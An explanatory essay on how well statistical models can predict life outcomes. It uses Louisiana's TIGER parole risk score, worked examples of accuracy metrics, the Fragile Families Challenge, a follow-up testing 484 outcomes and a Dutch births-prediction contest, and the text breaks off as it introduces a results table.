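# The unpredictability of life outcomes and what it means for AI decision systems

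## What a limit on prediction is and how it is measured

Life outcome prediction means using facts about a person's past to estimate something about their future, such as whether they will repay a loan, do well in a job, finish school or commit another crime. Doctors, landlords, employers, banks and judges regularly make such predictions, and many now rely on a score that a statistical model computes from records. Research since about 2017 has found that many of these predictions are only weakly accurate, even when the model has thousands of facts about each person. People often call this a "limit to prediction", but the phrase can mean several things, and the common accuracy figures also measure several different things.

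In Louisiana, a single risk score can block a prisoner's parole hearing. In April 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. In prison he had trained for a trade, attended anger management classes and signed up for drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible. A computerised score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) had rated his risk of reoffending as moderate, and a 2024 state law allows only prisoners rated low risk to go before the board. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. *Louisiana’s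 Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) still described the rule as current in May 2026.

Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER can predict that 40 out of 100 people will reoffend, but not which 40. An employer who ranks applicants by test score faces the same limit. The predicted rate for a group can be exactly right and still leave most of the uncertainty about any one person's outcome.

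### The prediction task

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) defines a prediction task as a set of features (the facts about a person that a model receives), a later outcome, and a training sample (the past cases from which the model learns). The time horizon is the gap between the last measured feature and the outcome. In the paper's own task, the features were survey answers about children from birth to age 9, the outcome was school grades at age 15, the horizon was six years, and the training sample had 2,121 children.

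The features TIGER uses in Louisiana are mostly facts from long ago: the crimes a prisoner committed, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. The outcome it predicts is recidivism, a return to crime. Louisiana State University, whose researchers helped build TIGER, describes recidivism as a return to prison within five years.

A limit on prediction is a property of a prediction task like this one, not of a person. Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history, but his hearing came in 2021, before the law changed. His warden told the board about his classes and his work on his addictions, and the board released him. When ProPublica spoke to him nearly four years later, he was driving a truck full time and had not violated his parole. The model gave the two men the same score partly because its features left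 out nearly everything the warden described. Adding features might distinguish the two men, but whether it would also improve prediction would have to be tested on data. The claim that "Alexander's future is unpredictable" has no definite meaning until someone states the features, the outcome, the time horizon and the sample.

The base rate, which is the share of people who have the outcome, also depends on the comparison group. In a follow-up on Louisiana, ProPublica cited corrections department figures showing a five-year recidivism rate of 22.2% for people released on parole and 40.3% for people released at the end of their sentences. Parole boards choose whom to release, so the gap alone does not prove that parole prevents crime. But a prisoner compared with the end-of-sentence group starts with almost double the estimated risk of one compared with the parole group, before a model uses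 any individual facts about him.

### Two parts of the error

Once the task is fixed, a little algebra splits the prediction error into two parts. X stands for a person's features, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues call people who share exactly the same X observationally identical, and the model must give all of them the same prediction. The prediction that minimizes the average squared error for such a group is its average outcome, E(Y | X). For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 and 0, this average is the share of the group who have the outcome, which is the group's risk.

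Each person's miss then has two pieces:

Y − f(X) = [Y − E(Y | X)] + [E(Y | X) − f(X)]

Square both sides and average over new people, whose outcomes the model did not see in training. The squaring produces a cross-product of the two brackets, and this averages to zero: among observationally identical people the second bracket is the same number for everyone, while the first averages to zero by the definition of an average. What remains is

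E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people with identical values for the chosen features. It does not depend on the prediction f, so no algorithm or human expert can lower it without changing the task. The other term is the learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for people with those values.

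The claim that "we just need more data" is too vague to be right or wrong, because more data can mean more cases or more features. More cases reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error, and so does a better algorithm. More features can lower the irreducible error, but they can also raise the learning error, because the number of possible combinations of feature values grows exponentially with the number of features and each combination becomes rarer in the sample. Lundberg and colleagues had 12,942 features. If each were a yes or no, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, the model would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from a survey that typically follows a few thousand people. Adding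 both cases and features can therefore raise or lower the total error.

### Scoring a perfect model

Suppose 300 people fall into three groups of 100, with true risks of 10%, 30% and 60%, and the features reveal only which group each person is in. A model with zero learning error would predict each person's risk as the true risk of their group.

| Group | True risk | Have the outcome | Do not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
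| Low | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Middle | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| High | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| All | 33% | 100 | 200 |

A model that assigns everyone their exact risk gets the best scores that any model could reach on this task. Those scores are the task's predictive ceiling.

**Accuracy** is the share of people whom the model classifies correctly. Someone has to choose a cut-off, usually 50%, to turn a risk into a yes or no. With that cut-off, the model predicts "yes" for the high group and "no" for everyone else. It classifies 90 + 70 + 60 = 220 of the 300 people correctly, or 73%. A rule that always predicts "no" classifies 200 correctly, or 67%, so knowing every risk exactly improves accuracy by less than seven percentage points.

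**Held-out R²** is the share of squared error that the model removes on unseen cases, compared with predicting the average for everyone. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no gain. In a group with risk p, the prediction is off by 1 − p for the share p of people who have the outcome and by p for the rest, so the average squared error is p(1 − p). For the three groups that is 0.09, 0.21 and 0.24, with a mean of 0.18. Predicting one third for everyone gives 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222, so R² is 1 − 0.18/0.222 = 0.19. According to *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, when the risks are exact, this ratio also equals the mean risk of people who have the outcome minus the mean risk of people who do not. Here that is 0.46 − 0.27, which again gives 0.19.

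**AUC** ("area under the curve") is the chance that a random person who had the outcome received a higher score than a random person who did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a model sorts 300 people into low, middle and high score groups of 100 each, and 10, 30 and 60 people in those groups have the outcome. Pairing each of the 100 people who had the outcome with each of the 200 who did not gives 20,000 pairs. The 10 in the low group tie with 90 people, which counts as 10 × 45 = 450 pairs. The 30 in the middle group score higher than 90 people and tie with 70, which adds 30 × (90 + 35) = 3,750. The 60 in the high group score higher than 160 and tie with 40, which adds 60 × (160 + 20) = 10,800. The total is 15,000, so the AUC is 15,000 / 20,000 = 0.75.

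**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The exact model is calibrated, so 30% of the people it puts at 30% have the outcome. A model that gives all 300 people the same 33% is also calibrated, but it cannot distinguish between them. Calibration and AUC are close to independent. Dividing the exact risks by ten, to 1%, 3% and 6%, leaves the AUC at 0.75 because the ranking has not changed, but lowers R² to −0.37, well below the score for guessing the average. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point about a real ovarian cancer model. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, even though doctors following the reduced probabilities would advise women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

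**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are true cases) and recall (the share of true cases that the model flags). With the high group flagged, precision and recall are both 60%, so F1 is 0.60. If the cut-off is lowered to 25%, the model also flags the middle group. Precision falls to 45% and recall rises to 90%, so F1 is still 0.60, although the number of people wrongly flagged rises from 40 to 110. Flagging all 300 people without a model gives an F1 of 0.50. An F1 score therefore means little without the base rate and the cut-off.

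**Skill** is how much a complex model improves on a simple benchmark model that uses one or a few obvious features. Suppose the benchmark uses only one feature, such as a long criminal record, which identifies the high-risk group but doesn't distinguish between the other two. It then assigns the three groups risks of 20%, 20% and 60%.

| | Same guess for all (33%) | One-feature benchmark | Exact risks |
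| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 67% | 73% | 73% |
| R² | 0 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| F1 (cut-off 50%) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The full model is no more accurate than the benchmark, because both flag the same 100 people. It does slightly better on R² and AUC. Most of what anyone can predict in this population comes from the one obvious fact.

An R² score alone reveals little about the source of a model's error. The benchmark has an R² of 0.16, but so would a model that had all the features, learned from too few cases, and predicted 20%, 30% and 50% for the groups. More cases would improve that model but not the benchmark, which already predicts the right average for each set of people it can distinguish.

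### Cut-offs and their costs

The 50% cut-off was a convention, and it is a bad one for most decisions. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a cut-off should depend on the harm of each kind of mistake. In their cancer example, doctors often use 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Likewise, a parole system that refused release at a risk of 25% would accept keeping up to three people in prison who would not have reoffended for each one who would. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a value judgement, which accuracy figures don't measure.

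Accuracy can even favour the wrong model when the cut-off changes. At 25%, the exact model flags the middle and high groups and is right about only 180 people, or 60%, which is worse than always predicting "no". A mistaken model that put the middle group at 20% would flag only the high group and score 73%. Statisticians call a measure improper if incorrect probabilities can beat the correct ones on average. Van Calster and colleagues find that every measure of this yes-or-no type is improper at relevant cut-offs other than 50% or the base rate. They examined 32 measures, asking whether each was proper and whether it either assessed only statistical performance or correctly accounted for the consequences of mistakes. Only F1 failed both tests. They recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, the spread of predicted risks among people with and without the outcome, and a measure of whether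 decisions improve. They also reject using an AUC threshold to call a model "useful", because AUC ignores the consequences of mistakes.

### How good a perfect score can look

The three groups are invented, but van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated a more general case. He gave each of 100,000 simulated people a risk and then drew their outcome with that probability, so the risk score was correct by construction. With risks in a bell curve around 50%, this perfect score had an AUC of only 0.67 and an R² of about 8%. With risks spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the figures were 0.83 and 33%. When most people's risks were near 0% or 100%, they rose to 0.93 and 61%. Narrowing the bell curve to the range from 25% to 75% lowered the AUC to 0.58, which most researchers would call poor.

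So the ceiling depends on how widely the true risks differ between people. These values are not universal, though, and van Dalen goes too far when he suggests that tools with a higher AUC must be less accurate about individual risks. An older proof had put the highest AUC of any perfectly calibrated model at 0.83. In *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016) pointed out that this proof assumes evenly spread risks, and constructed calibrated models with any AUC between 0.5 and 1. In their models, the AUC depends on how well the measured features separate people who have the outcome from people who do not.

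To extend the example, suppose someone discovers another fact that divides the high group in half, with 50 people at 90% risk and 50 at 30%. The group's average risk is still 60%, so both the old and new models are correctly calibrated. Yet accuracy rises from 73% to 80%, AUC from 0.75 to 0.79 and R² from 0.19 to about 0.33, while F1 at the 50% cut-off stays at 0.60. The average squared error falls from 0.18 to 0.15, even though all of the 0.18 had counted as irreducible.

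### Is any error really irreducible?

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to the language of unpredictability, arguing that any statement that an outcome is unpredictable depends on the information available. They prefer an older distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance itself and would remain however much anyone knew, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge that someone could in principle gain. On this view, much of what researchers call irreducible is epistemic, and new kinds of data may remove it.

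Their formula starts from the current prediction and adds three possible gains: from choosing and measuring the features perfectly, from measuring the outcome perfectly, and from finding the true function that connects the two. Only the error left after all three is aleatoric, or irreducible. Nobody can know that prediction has reached this limit, because nobody knows what data people will be able to collect in future. Their example is epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work), which only recently became possible to measure. They also worry that talk of irreducible error will persuade people to give up on predictions that could one day help prevent bad outcomes.

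Much of this objection is compatible with the two-part split. Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error relative to a task and state that changing the task can lower it. The objection is strongest against people who drop that qualifier and conclude from "this survey could not predict the outcome" that nothing could. But it doesn't support confidence that outcomes are predictable either, because if the final ceiling is unknowable, no one can know that it is high. Yan and Rahal write that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future", though nothing in their framework makes this likely, and they accept that the aleatoric part may be large.

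An institution makes its decisions with the data it has today. The letter that cancelled Alexander's hearing was based on a fixed list of features, and data that might be added later could not help him or the state. The limit that matters for such a decision is the limit on prediction in the institution's own task, which can be estimated, unlike the final ceiling on prediction.

I think the reply is correct, but it does not let the institution off. Louisiana chose its task.

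Before 2024 its parole board routinely looked at disciplinary records and completed programmes, but the state barred people from hearings using a score that left this information out. The state may have been able to reduce some of the error that is irreducible within that task, or at least to test for it.

### Chance, missing features and badly measured outcomes

It therefore helps to ask where the error in a given system comes from. The two vocabularies sort the sources differently.

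| Source of error | Within a fixed task | Type of uncertainty | What could reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | Irreducible | Aleatoric | Only a different outcome or time horizon |
| Missing or crude features | Irreducible | Epistemic | Measuring more, or measuring better |
| Random mistakes in the recorded outcome | Irreducible | Epistemic | Better records |
| Too few cases, or a poor model | Learning error | Epistemic | More cases, better algorithms |

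Even the part due to chance depends on what is being predicted. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now. A shorter horizon leaves less time for chance events to change the outcome. They also note that "whether somebody will have a child" and "when" involve different amounts of chance.

The split of the high group illustrated a missing feature, where the group's 60% was a mixture of 90% and 30%. Within the original task, a missing feature looks exactly like chance. Researchers can tell the two apart only by collecting the extra fact, so some go back to the people themselves, as Lundberg and colleagues did when they interviewed 40 families from their study.

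A badly measured outcome is easier to overlook, because it affects both the model and the data used to test it. Suppose the records for the original three groups are wrong for a random 10% of people, in both directions. The recorded risks become 18%, 34% and 58%. The best possible R² falls from 0.19 to 0.12 and the best AUC from 0.75 to 0.69, even though people's actual outcomes are as predictable as before. Hiring researchers constantly face this problem because the outcome they study is usually a supervisor's rating, and they have a formula to correct for it.

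Recording errors that follow a pattern can raise the best possible R². Suppose the records catch every outcome in the high group but only half of those in the other two, perhaps because police watch the high group more closely. The recorded risks are now 5%, 15% and 60%, and the best R² rises to 0.29. The model appears about 50% better only because of uneven recording. Something like this is a concern in Louisiana. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that Black and white people use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate, but that police arrest Black people more often because they patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. Where arrests or convictions stand in for crime, a high score on held-out data can partly measure how well a model predicts police behaviour.

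## The Fragile Families Challenge and its extension to 484 outcomes

In 2017 researchers at Princeton University ran a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave teams the same facts about the same families, asked them to predict the same six outcomes, and scored every entry in the same way. None of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions was very accurate. When one model predicts badly, its builder may have done a poor job, but it is much harder to explain the results of all 160 teams that way.

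### The common task method

The contest followed the common task method, in which an organiser chooses the data, the outcome and the measure of error, keeps some of the outcomes secret, and lets participants use any technique. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), the US defence research agency DARPA made the method standard in AI research in the late 1980s. AI researchers had repeatedly promised more than they delivered, and the agency needed a way to check whether they were making progress.

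In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, the main report on the Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) argue that the method makes a surprising result hard to dismiss. Overfitting (a model memorising quirks of its training cases) cannot explain surprisingly high accuracy, because the organisers score everyone on outcomes that no participant has seen. Some entries did overfit, with an R² close to 1 on the training families and close to 0 on new ones. If accuracy is surprisingly low, one researcher's choices cannot be the reason, because many other people made different choices and did no better. The sample, the features or the methods available in 2017 could still be the reason, because all the teams shared them.

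The data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. It deliberately included a high share of births to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed mothers and fathers, and later also caregivers, teachers and the children themselves. They also visited homes, measured the children's height and weight, and tested their vocabulary and reading. By 2020 other researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using these data. The timing was lucky for the organisers, because they had collected the age-15 answers but had not yet released them to outsiders.

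Each team received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half of the families, the teams also received the six outcomes at age 15. The organisers withheld the outcomes of the other half, using a quarter of them for a public leaderboard during the contest and the rest for a single final test.

This design made the task easier than real forecasting because the teams could learn from age-15 outcomes in the same cohort. An institution has to learn from people who came earlier, and the patterns may have changed since then.

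### The results and the four-variable benchmark

The table gives the best held-out R² that Salganik and colleagues reported for each outcome. The last column converts each R² into the reduction in typical error (the square root of the average squared error) compared with predicting the average for everyone.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material hardship (such as going hungry or missing rent) | 0.23 | 12% |
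| Child's grade point average (GPA) | 0.19 | 10% |
| Child's grit (self-rated perseverance) | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction of the household | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver's participation in job training | 0.05 | 3% |
| Caregiver's layoff from a job | 0.03 | 2% |

For GPA, which ran from 1 to 4, guessing the average gave a typical error of about 0.65 points. The best model reduced that to about 0.59. About 6% of the test households reported an eviction. If the best eviction model was calibrated, its R² of 0.05 means it gave evicted households an average risk of roughly 11%, compared with 6% for everyone else.

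*Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2018) describes the careful work of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology team that won three of the six categories. The team first dropped variables that barely varied or were mostly missing, which left 5,168. It then turned each possible answer to a multiple-choice question into a separate feature, which raised the count to 24,864, or about six features for every family. The team built a linear model that shrinks weak effects and several models that combine many decision trees, then submitted an average of their predictions, weighted by leaderboard rank. The team's predictions were at most 20% better than guessing the average. Some of the most important features in its strongest single model were earlier measurements of nearly the same thing as the outcome.

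The organisers' simple benchmark used the same kind of feature. A domain expert picked four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself (or a close proxy) at age 9. A linear or logistic regression on these four did only slightly worse than the best submission and better than many others.

The ranking of the winners was partly luck. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that when the organisers repeatedly redrew the test families at random, the top GPA model changed more than half the time. Salganik and colleagues add that picking the best of 160 entries on the test data slightly overstates the winner's accuracy. Neither problem matters much for the main result, because all the scores were low.

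### What the agreement between teams means

The teams used very different techniques but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Much of this pattern follows mathematically from the low accuracy of the predictions, so it is weaker evidence that the teams had reached a limit than it may seem.

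If two calibrated models of GPA each had an R² of 0.19, their predictions would be closer to each other on average than to the real grades, even if the two sets of predictions were uncorrelated. The variance of each set would be 19% of the variance of real grades, so the average squared distance between the sets would be 38% of that variance. The average squared distance from either set to the real grades would be 81% of it.

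The failure of ensembles is better evidence. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which helps when the models have captured different information. With the two uncorrelated models, simple averaging would raise R² from 0.19 to about 0.29, and the best combination would reach 0.38. Salganik and colleagues combined the submissions and found no substantial improvement, which suggests that the teams had found mostly the same signal.

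However, the teams had also learned from the same training families, only 1,165 of which had a usable GPA. If chance patterns in that sample misled one team, they probably misled others similarly. So we cannot use the teams' agreement to tell irreducible error from a learning error they shared.

Salganik and colleagues also compared the prediction errors for each family. Every team predicted many families accurately and made large errors on the same few, so the size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. The hardest cases were children with unusually high or low grades and, for the yes-or-no outcomes, households where the event happened. Low accuracy also explains much of this pattern, because a model with little information predicts something near the average for everyone and makes its largest errors on people far from it. Large errors don't show that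 these families had unusually chaotic lives. Lundberg and colleagues later used the errors to choose whom to interview, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had got wrong.

### Can researchers understand what they cannot predict?

Researchers had used these data in hundreds of articles to explain how children's lives develop, but they could not use the same data to predict how a given child's life would turn out. Salganik and colleagues, who organised the Challenge, offer three ways to reconcile these findings. Researchers may understand less than they think, prediction may be a poor test of understanding, or the existing understanding may be correct but incomplete because it lacks a theory of why outcomes should be hard to predict.

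In the commentary *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, Garip (2020) points out that prediction is not a typical goal of social science. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

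A low R² alone cannot settle this, because researchers could understand average outcomes completely and still get one. In the invented population with risks of 10%, 30% and 60%, a model that used the exact risks also had an R² of 0.19. Someone could know exactly how much a mother's education changes the average grade and still predict one child's grade poorly. The benchmark result is harder to dismiss. If thousands of carefully chosen measurements barely improve on predictions from four obvious ones, then either the other measurements carry little extra information about these outcomes, or about 2,000 training families are too few to extract it.

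### From six outcomes to 484

The organisers had chosen the six outcomes by hand, and others might have been easier to predict. In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues returned to the same study and tested 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*. They started with all 1,616 variables in the main age-15 file and added 41 scales (scores that combine several answers) and two outcomes from the Challenge. They then removed 1,175 variables that did not suit the method, including several hundred questions that only some respondents had to answer. They also left out two questions related to sexual orientation, because tools that predict it could cause harm without any obvious benefit.

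Designing a custom model for each outcome would have taken too long, so the researchers automated the process. For each outcome, the program combined two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of selecting features (keeping from 1 to 50 of them), and 17 types of model, with up to 64 settings for each type. This produced up to 15,160 models per outcome.

With that many attempts, some models will look good by luck, so the researchers divided the families into five parts. They trained and chose the best procedure on four parts and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this until every part had been used for scoring. They also set aside half of the families, so the published results come from the other 2,121. After the journal's reviewers have commented, the researchers will run the finished procedure once on the half they set aside and, if the results are similar, on all 4,242.

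Automation does not seem to have made the models worse than hand-built ones. For all five outcomes that both studies predicted, the winning Challenge score fell within the 95% confidence interval of the automated score, though the Challenge score was slightly higher for four of them.

The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. R² was zero or below for 31% of outcomes, so for these the chosen procedure did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable.

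| Outcome at age 15 | R², full procedure | R², one feature | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Body mass index (BMI), measured at home | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Skin colour, as rated by the interviewer | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Weight | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

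The same program, with the same families and the same six-year gap, predicted height and household income fairly well. The low scores for other outcomes therefore do not come from a broken procedure or from the gap alone, but they could still come from the small sample. One or two features contain nearly all of the signal for height, and a model can learn such a pattern from 2,000 families. If the signal for grit were spread over hundreds of features, a model would need many more families to find it.

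The median also depends on what the questionnaire asked, so it doesn't describe life outcomes in general. The 484 outcomes include the number of school days on which the teenager eats breakfast and whether the home was dark inside. Cantrell and colleagues describe them as a census of the study's outcomes that met their criteria, not a random sample of all possible outcomes.

### Why height had so much skill

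Cantrell and colleagues measured skill as the gain in R² over a regression on the single feature with the strongest linear association with the outcome, a benchmark that required no expert. The median skill was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06.

For 31% of outcomes, the one-feature model did better than the model selected by the full search, even though the one-feature model was among the candidates. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between models with so few cases. It is also direct evidence of learning error, since a better model was available but the data were too noisy to identify it.

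Height was an exception, with a skill of 0.29. This apparent skill arose because the benchmark left out an obvious predictor, the child's earlier height. The single best feature, the child's sex, gave an R² of 0.33. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9 by hand, the two-feature model reached 0.62, the same as the full procedure.

Skill therefore depends on the benchmark, and a weak benchmark makes a complex model look better. The one-feature benchmark was about as weak as a serious benchmark can be, yet the full procedure typically beat it by only 0.01, which strengthens the main finding. The four-variable expert model in the Challenge was a stronger benchmark for the outcomes it covered.

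Low skill can also mislead, by making a predictable outcome look unpredictable. Household income was one of the ten most predictable outcomes, but it had zero skill because a regression on a single feature predicted it as well as the complex model did. An agency that wanted to know which families would have low incomes six years later could have made useful predictions with that regression. Zero skill means that the added complexity didn't improve the predictions, and R² is still needed to measure how accurate they were.

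### Which outcomes were easier

Cantrell and colleagues found only modest patterns in how predictable the 484 outcomes were. Physical characteristics were the most predictable. Outcomes about a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about the teenager. One possible reason is that researchers had already asked parents many of the same questions in earlier years, but had not asked the children about dating or grade point averages at age nine. However, parents' outcomes were more predictable both among questions with an earlier version and among those without one. Adult lives may be more stable, although the researchers could not rule out other differences between the two kinds of outcome.

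Scales had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. The researchers had expected this, because combining several answers cancels out some of the random noise in each.

The BMI results also suggest that noisy measurement lowers the scores. The R² was 0.59 for BMI measured at home by the study's staff, but 0.42 for BMI calculated from the height and weight that teenagers reported. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures may come from different groups of teenagers, and height itself showed almost no such gap. Still, all six Challenge outcomes came from people's own reports, so some of the error in predicting grades or grit is probably error in the reports.

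### How far the results reach

The Challenge results give a lower bound on the theoretical ceiling for prediction, but they do not measure the ceiling itself. Apart from sampling error, a held-out R² of 0.19 shows that the ceiling for that task is at least 0.19, and it does not rule out a ceiling of 0.3 or 0.5. Adding more teams makes a much higher ceiling less plausible only if the teams had enough data to approach it. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a 2025 review, nevertheless treats the results as revealing structural constraints on life-course prediction. It also argues that the long gap before the outcome substantially lowers the ceiling, and the gap probably does matter.

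The Challenge teams may have predicted poorly because they had too little data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) leaves the cause open. It considers the sample size, the study design, missing values and the possibility that lives are inherently unpredictable over six years. About 73% of the cells in the Challenge data were empty, often because a question did not apply to that family. Several teams tried elaborate ways of filling the gaps and gained little, so missing values alone seem an unlikely explanation. Sample size is harder to rule out because the data had more features than families. The planned run on all 4,242 families will double the sample and give a first indication of how much the additional families improve prediction.

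The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. This omission may have raised the task's irreducible error. Someone predicting evictions in practice, for example, would probably want to know the city and its rents.

Cantrell and colleagues compare their setting with the predictive models that US social services and courts use. The study's families resemble the people whom these agencies deal with, since many are poor and many are not white. The prediction tasks differ, and the differences push accuracy in both directions:

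- Agencies often have records on many more people, which should help.
- They usually know less about each person, which should hurt. In a Dutch contest on predicting births, a small survey did better than registers of the whole population.
- They often predict weeks or months ahead instead of six years, which should help.
- They can tailor a model to one outcome, which may help.
- They apply a model to later years than the ones it learned from, which should hurt if patterns change.

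Nobody can add these up without the agency's own data. The median of 0.03 therefore doesn't estimate how well a child-protection model works, and such a model needs its own test of accuracy and skill. Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers check whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the intended use, whether a complex model beats a simple one or a human expert, and whether any improvement justifies the extra cost. They say these tests should ideally use government records, though legal and privacy rules make many of those records hard for researchers to obtain.

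### The argument from validity theory

Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the strongest claim that people draw from the Challenge, that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They use validity theory, which psychologists developed to decide which conclusions a test score supports. On this view, a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and each assumption needs its own evidence. They break the inference from the models' poor scores to inherent unpredictability into steps, and the argument is no better supported than its least supported step.

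It is sound to generalise the Challenge's results from the test families to similar families, because the organisers kept the test outcomes secret. The evidence is mixed on whether the results also generalise to other prediction tasks. Many studies of other outcomes also find low accuracy, but one study of people in their forties reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages (on a logarithmic scale), and another predicted student dropout well. The 484 outcomes do little to settle this question, because they include hundreds that are weakly predictable and a few, such as household income, that are as predictable as those wages.

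The next step depends on "life outcomes" being one kind of thing. Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt this, because outcomes vary so much and the Challenge covered mostly disadvantaged urban families with children at a volatile age. The gap Cantrell and colleagues found between parents and teenagers is consistent with that doubt.

The final step, inferring inherent unpredictability from poor performance, is valid only if two conditions hold. First, the models must be varied enough, and the data large enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible one. Second, the poor performance must not come from missing features or a badly defined outcome. The 160 teams' models were varied enough. The authors think the sample may have been too small, and they cite the interviews with Challenge families as evidence that important features were missing. They conclude that the results do not support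 the strong claim.

A claim about the limit of this particular task needs only the first condition, because missing features count as part of the irreducible error once the task is fixed. A claim that lives are unpredictable whatever anyone measures needs both conditions. The Challenge comes much closer to supporting the narrower claim. A larger sample could test that claim, but no sample size could establish the broader one.

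Freiesleben and Zezulka accept a narrower conclusion. They hold that many life outcomes are predictable to some extent, but that accuracy is very likely to be low with the data typically available, particularly for young and marginalised people. They also accept that simple models are often competitive with complex ones. This last claim has the firmest support, since it held for the six Challenge outcomes and for most of the 484. The two studies alone are not enough to support the claim about typically available data, because an agency's records differ from this survey in all the ways that Cantrell and colleagues describe.

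The authors also point out that underestimating and overestimating predictability can both do harm. If officials wrongly believe that outcomes are unpredictable, they may give up on models that would have made help more effective or more consistent. Too much faith in prediction may lead them to spend public money badly and harm the people they meant to help. Even with a correct estimate of a model's accuracy, officials deciding whether to use it would also need to consider what the decision is for, whether the model treats groups fairly and how it changes the system around it.

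## The Dutch births contest and its simulated ceiling

The Fragile Families Challenge left open whether its teams predicted poorly because they had only about 2,000 training families. A Dutch contest tested that explanation in 2024. Researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands would have a child within three years, and some teams could train their models on data from about four million people. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and estimates how well anyone could predict births if the only remaining uncertainty came from conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure.

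### The contest and its results

The contest, called PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands), covered people aged 18 to 45 at the end of 2020. Teams received data up to 2020 and predicted who would have at least one new child, biological or adopted, in 2021–2023. Births are easy to define and the records contain few mistakes, so measurement error in the outcome is a small problem here. Such error may have lowered the Challenge scores for grades and grit.

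In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams made 69 valid submissions using the LISS panel, a Dutch household survey that began in 2007. It provided more than 30,000 variables on work, health, money, values, relationships and plans for children. About 10% of its members leave each year, so the organisers could establish the outcome for only 1,382 of the 6,877 people in the target group. Teams trained their models on 987 of them, and the organisers tested the models on the other 395. The organisers kept members of the same household in the same group, because otherwise a model could use what it had learned about one member to predict the outcome for another (Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024, *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data*).

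In the second phase, 12 teams made 11 valid submissions using register data, the government records that cover the whole population. For 5.9 million people, these records described households, incomes, education, jobs, benefits and homes, and linked each person to relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. Many of the records went back to the mid-1990s. The organisers left out medical treatment as too sensitive, and the records contained nothing about what people wanted or planned. About four million people were available for training and more than a million for the final test.

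The table compares the best model for each data source with simple benchmarks. The demographic benchmark is a logistic regression on age, sex, education, partnership status, whether the person has children, and the age of the youngest child. The intentions benchmark uses one variable built from two survey questions about whether people think they will have more children and how soon they hope to have the next one.

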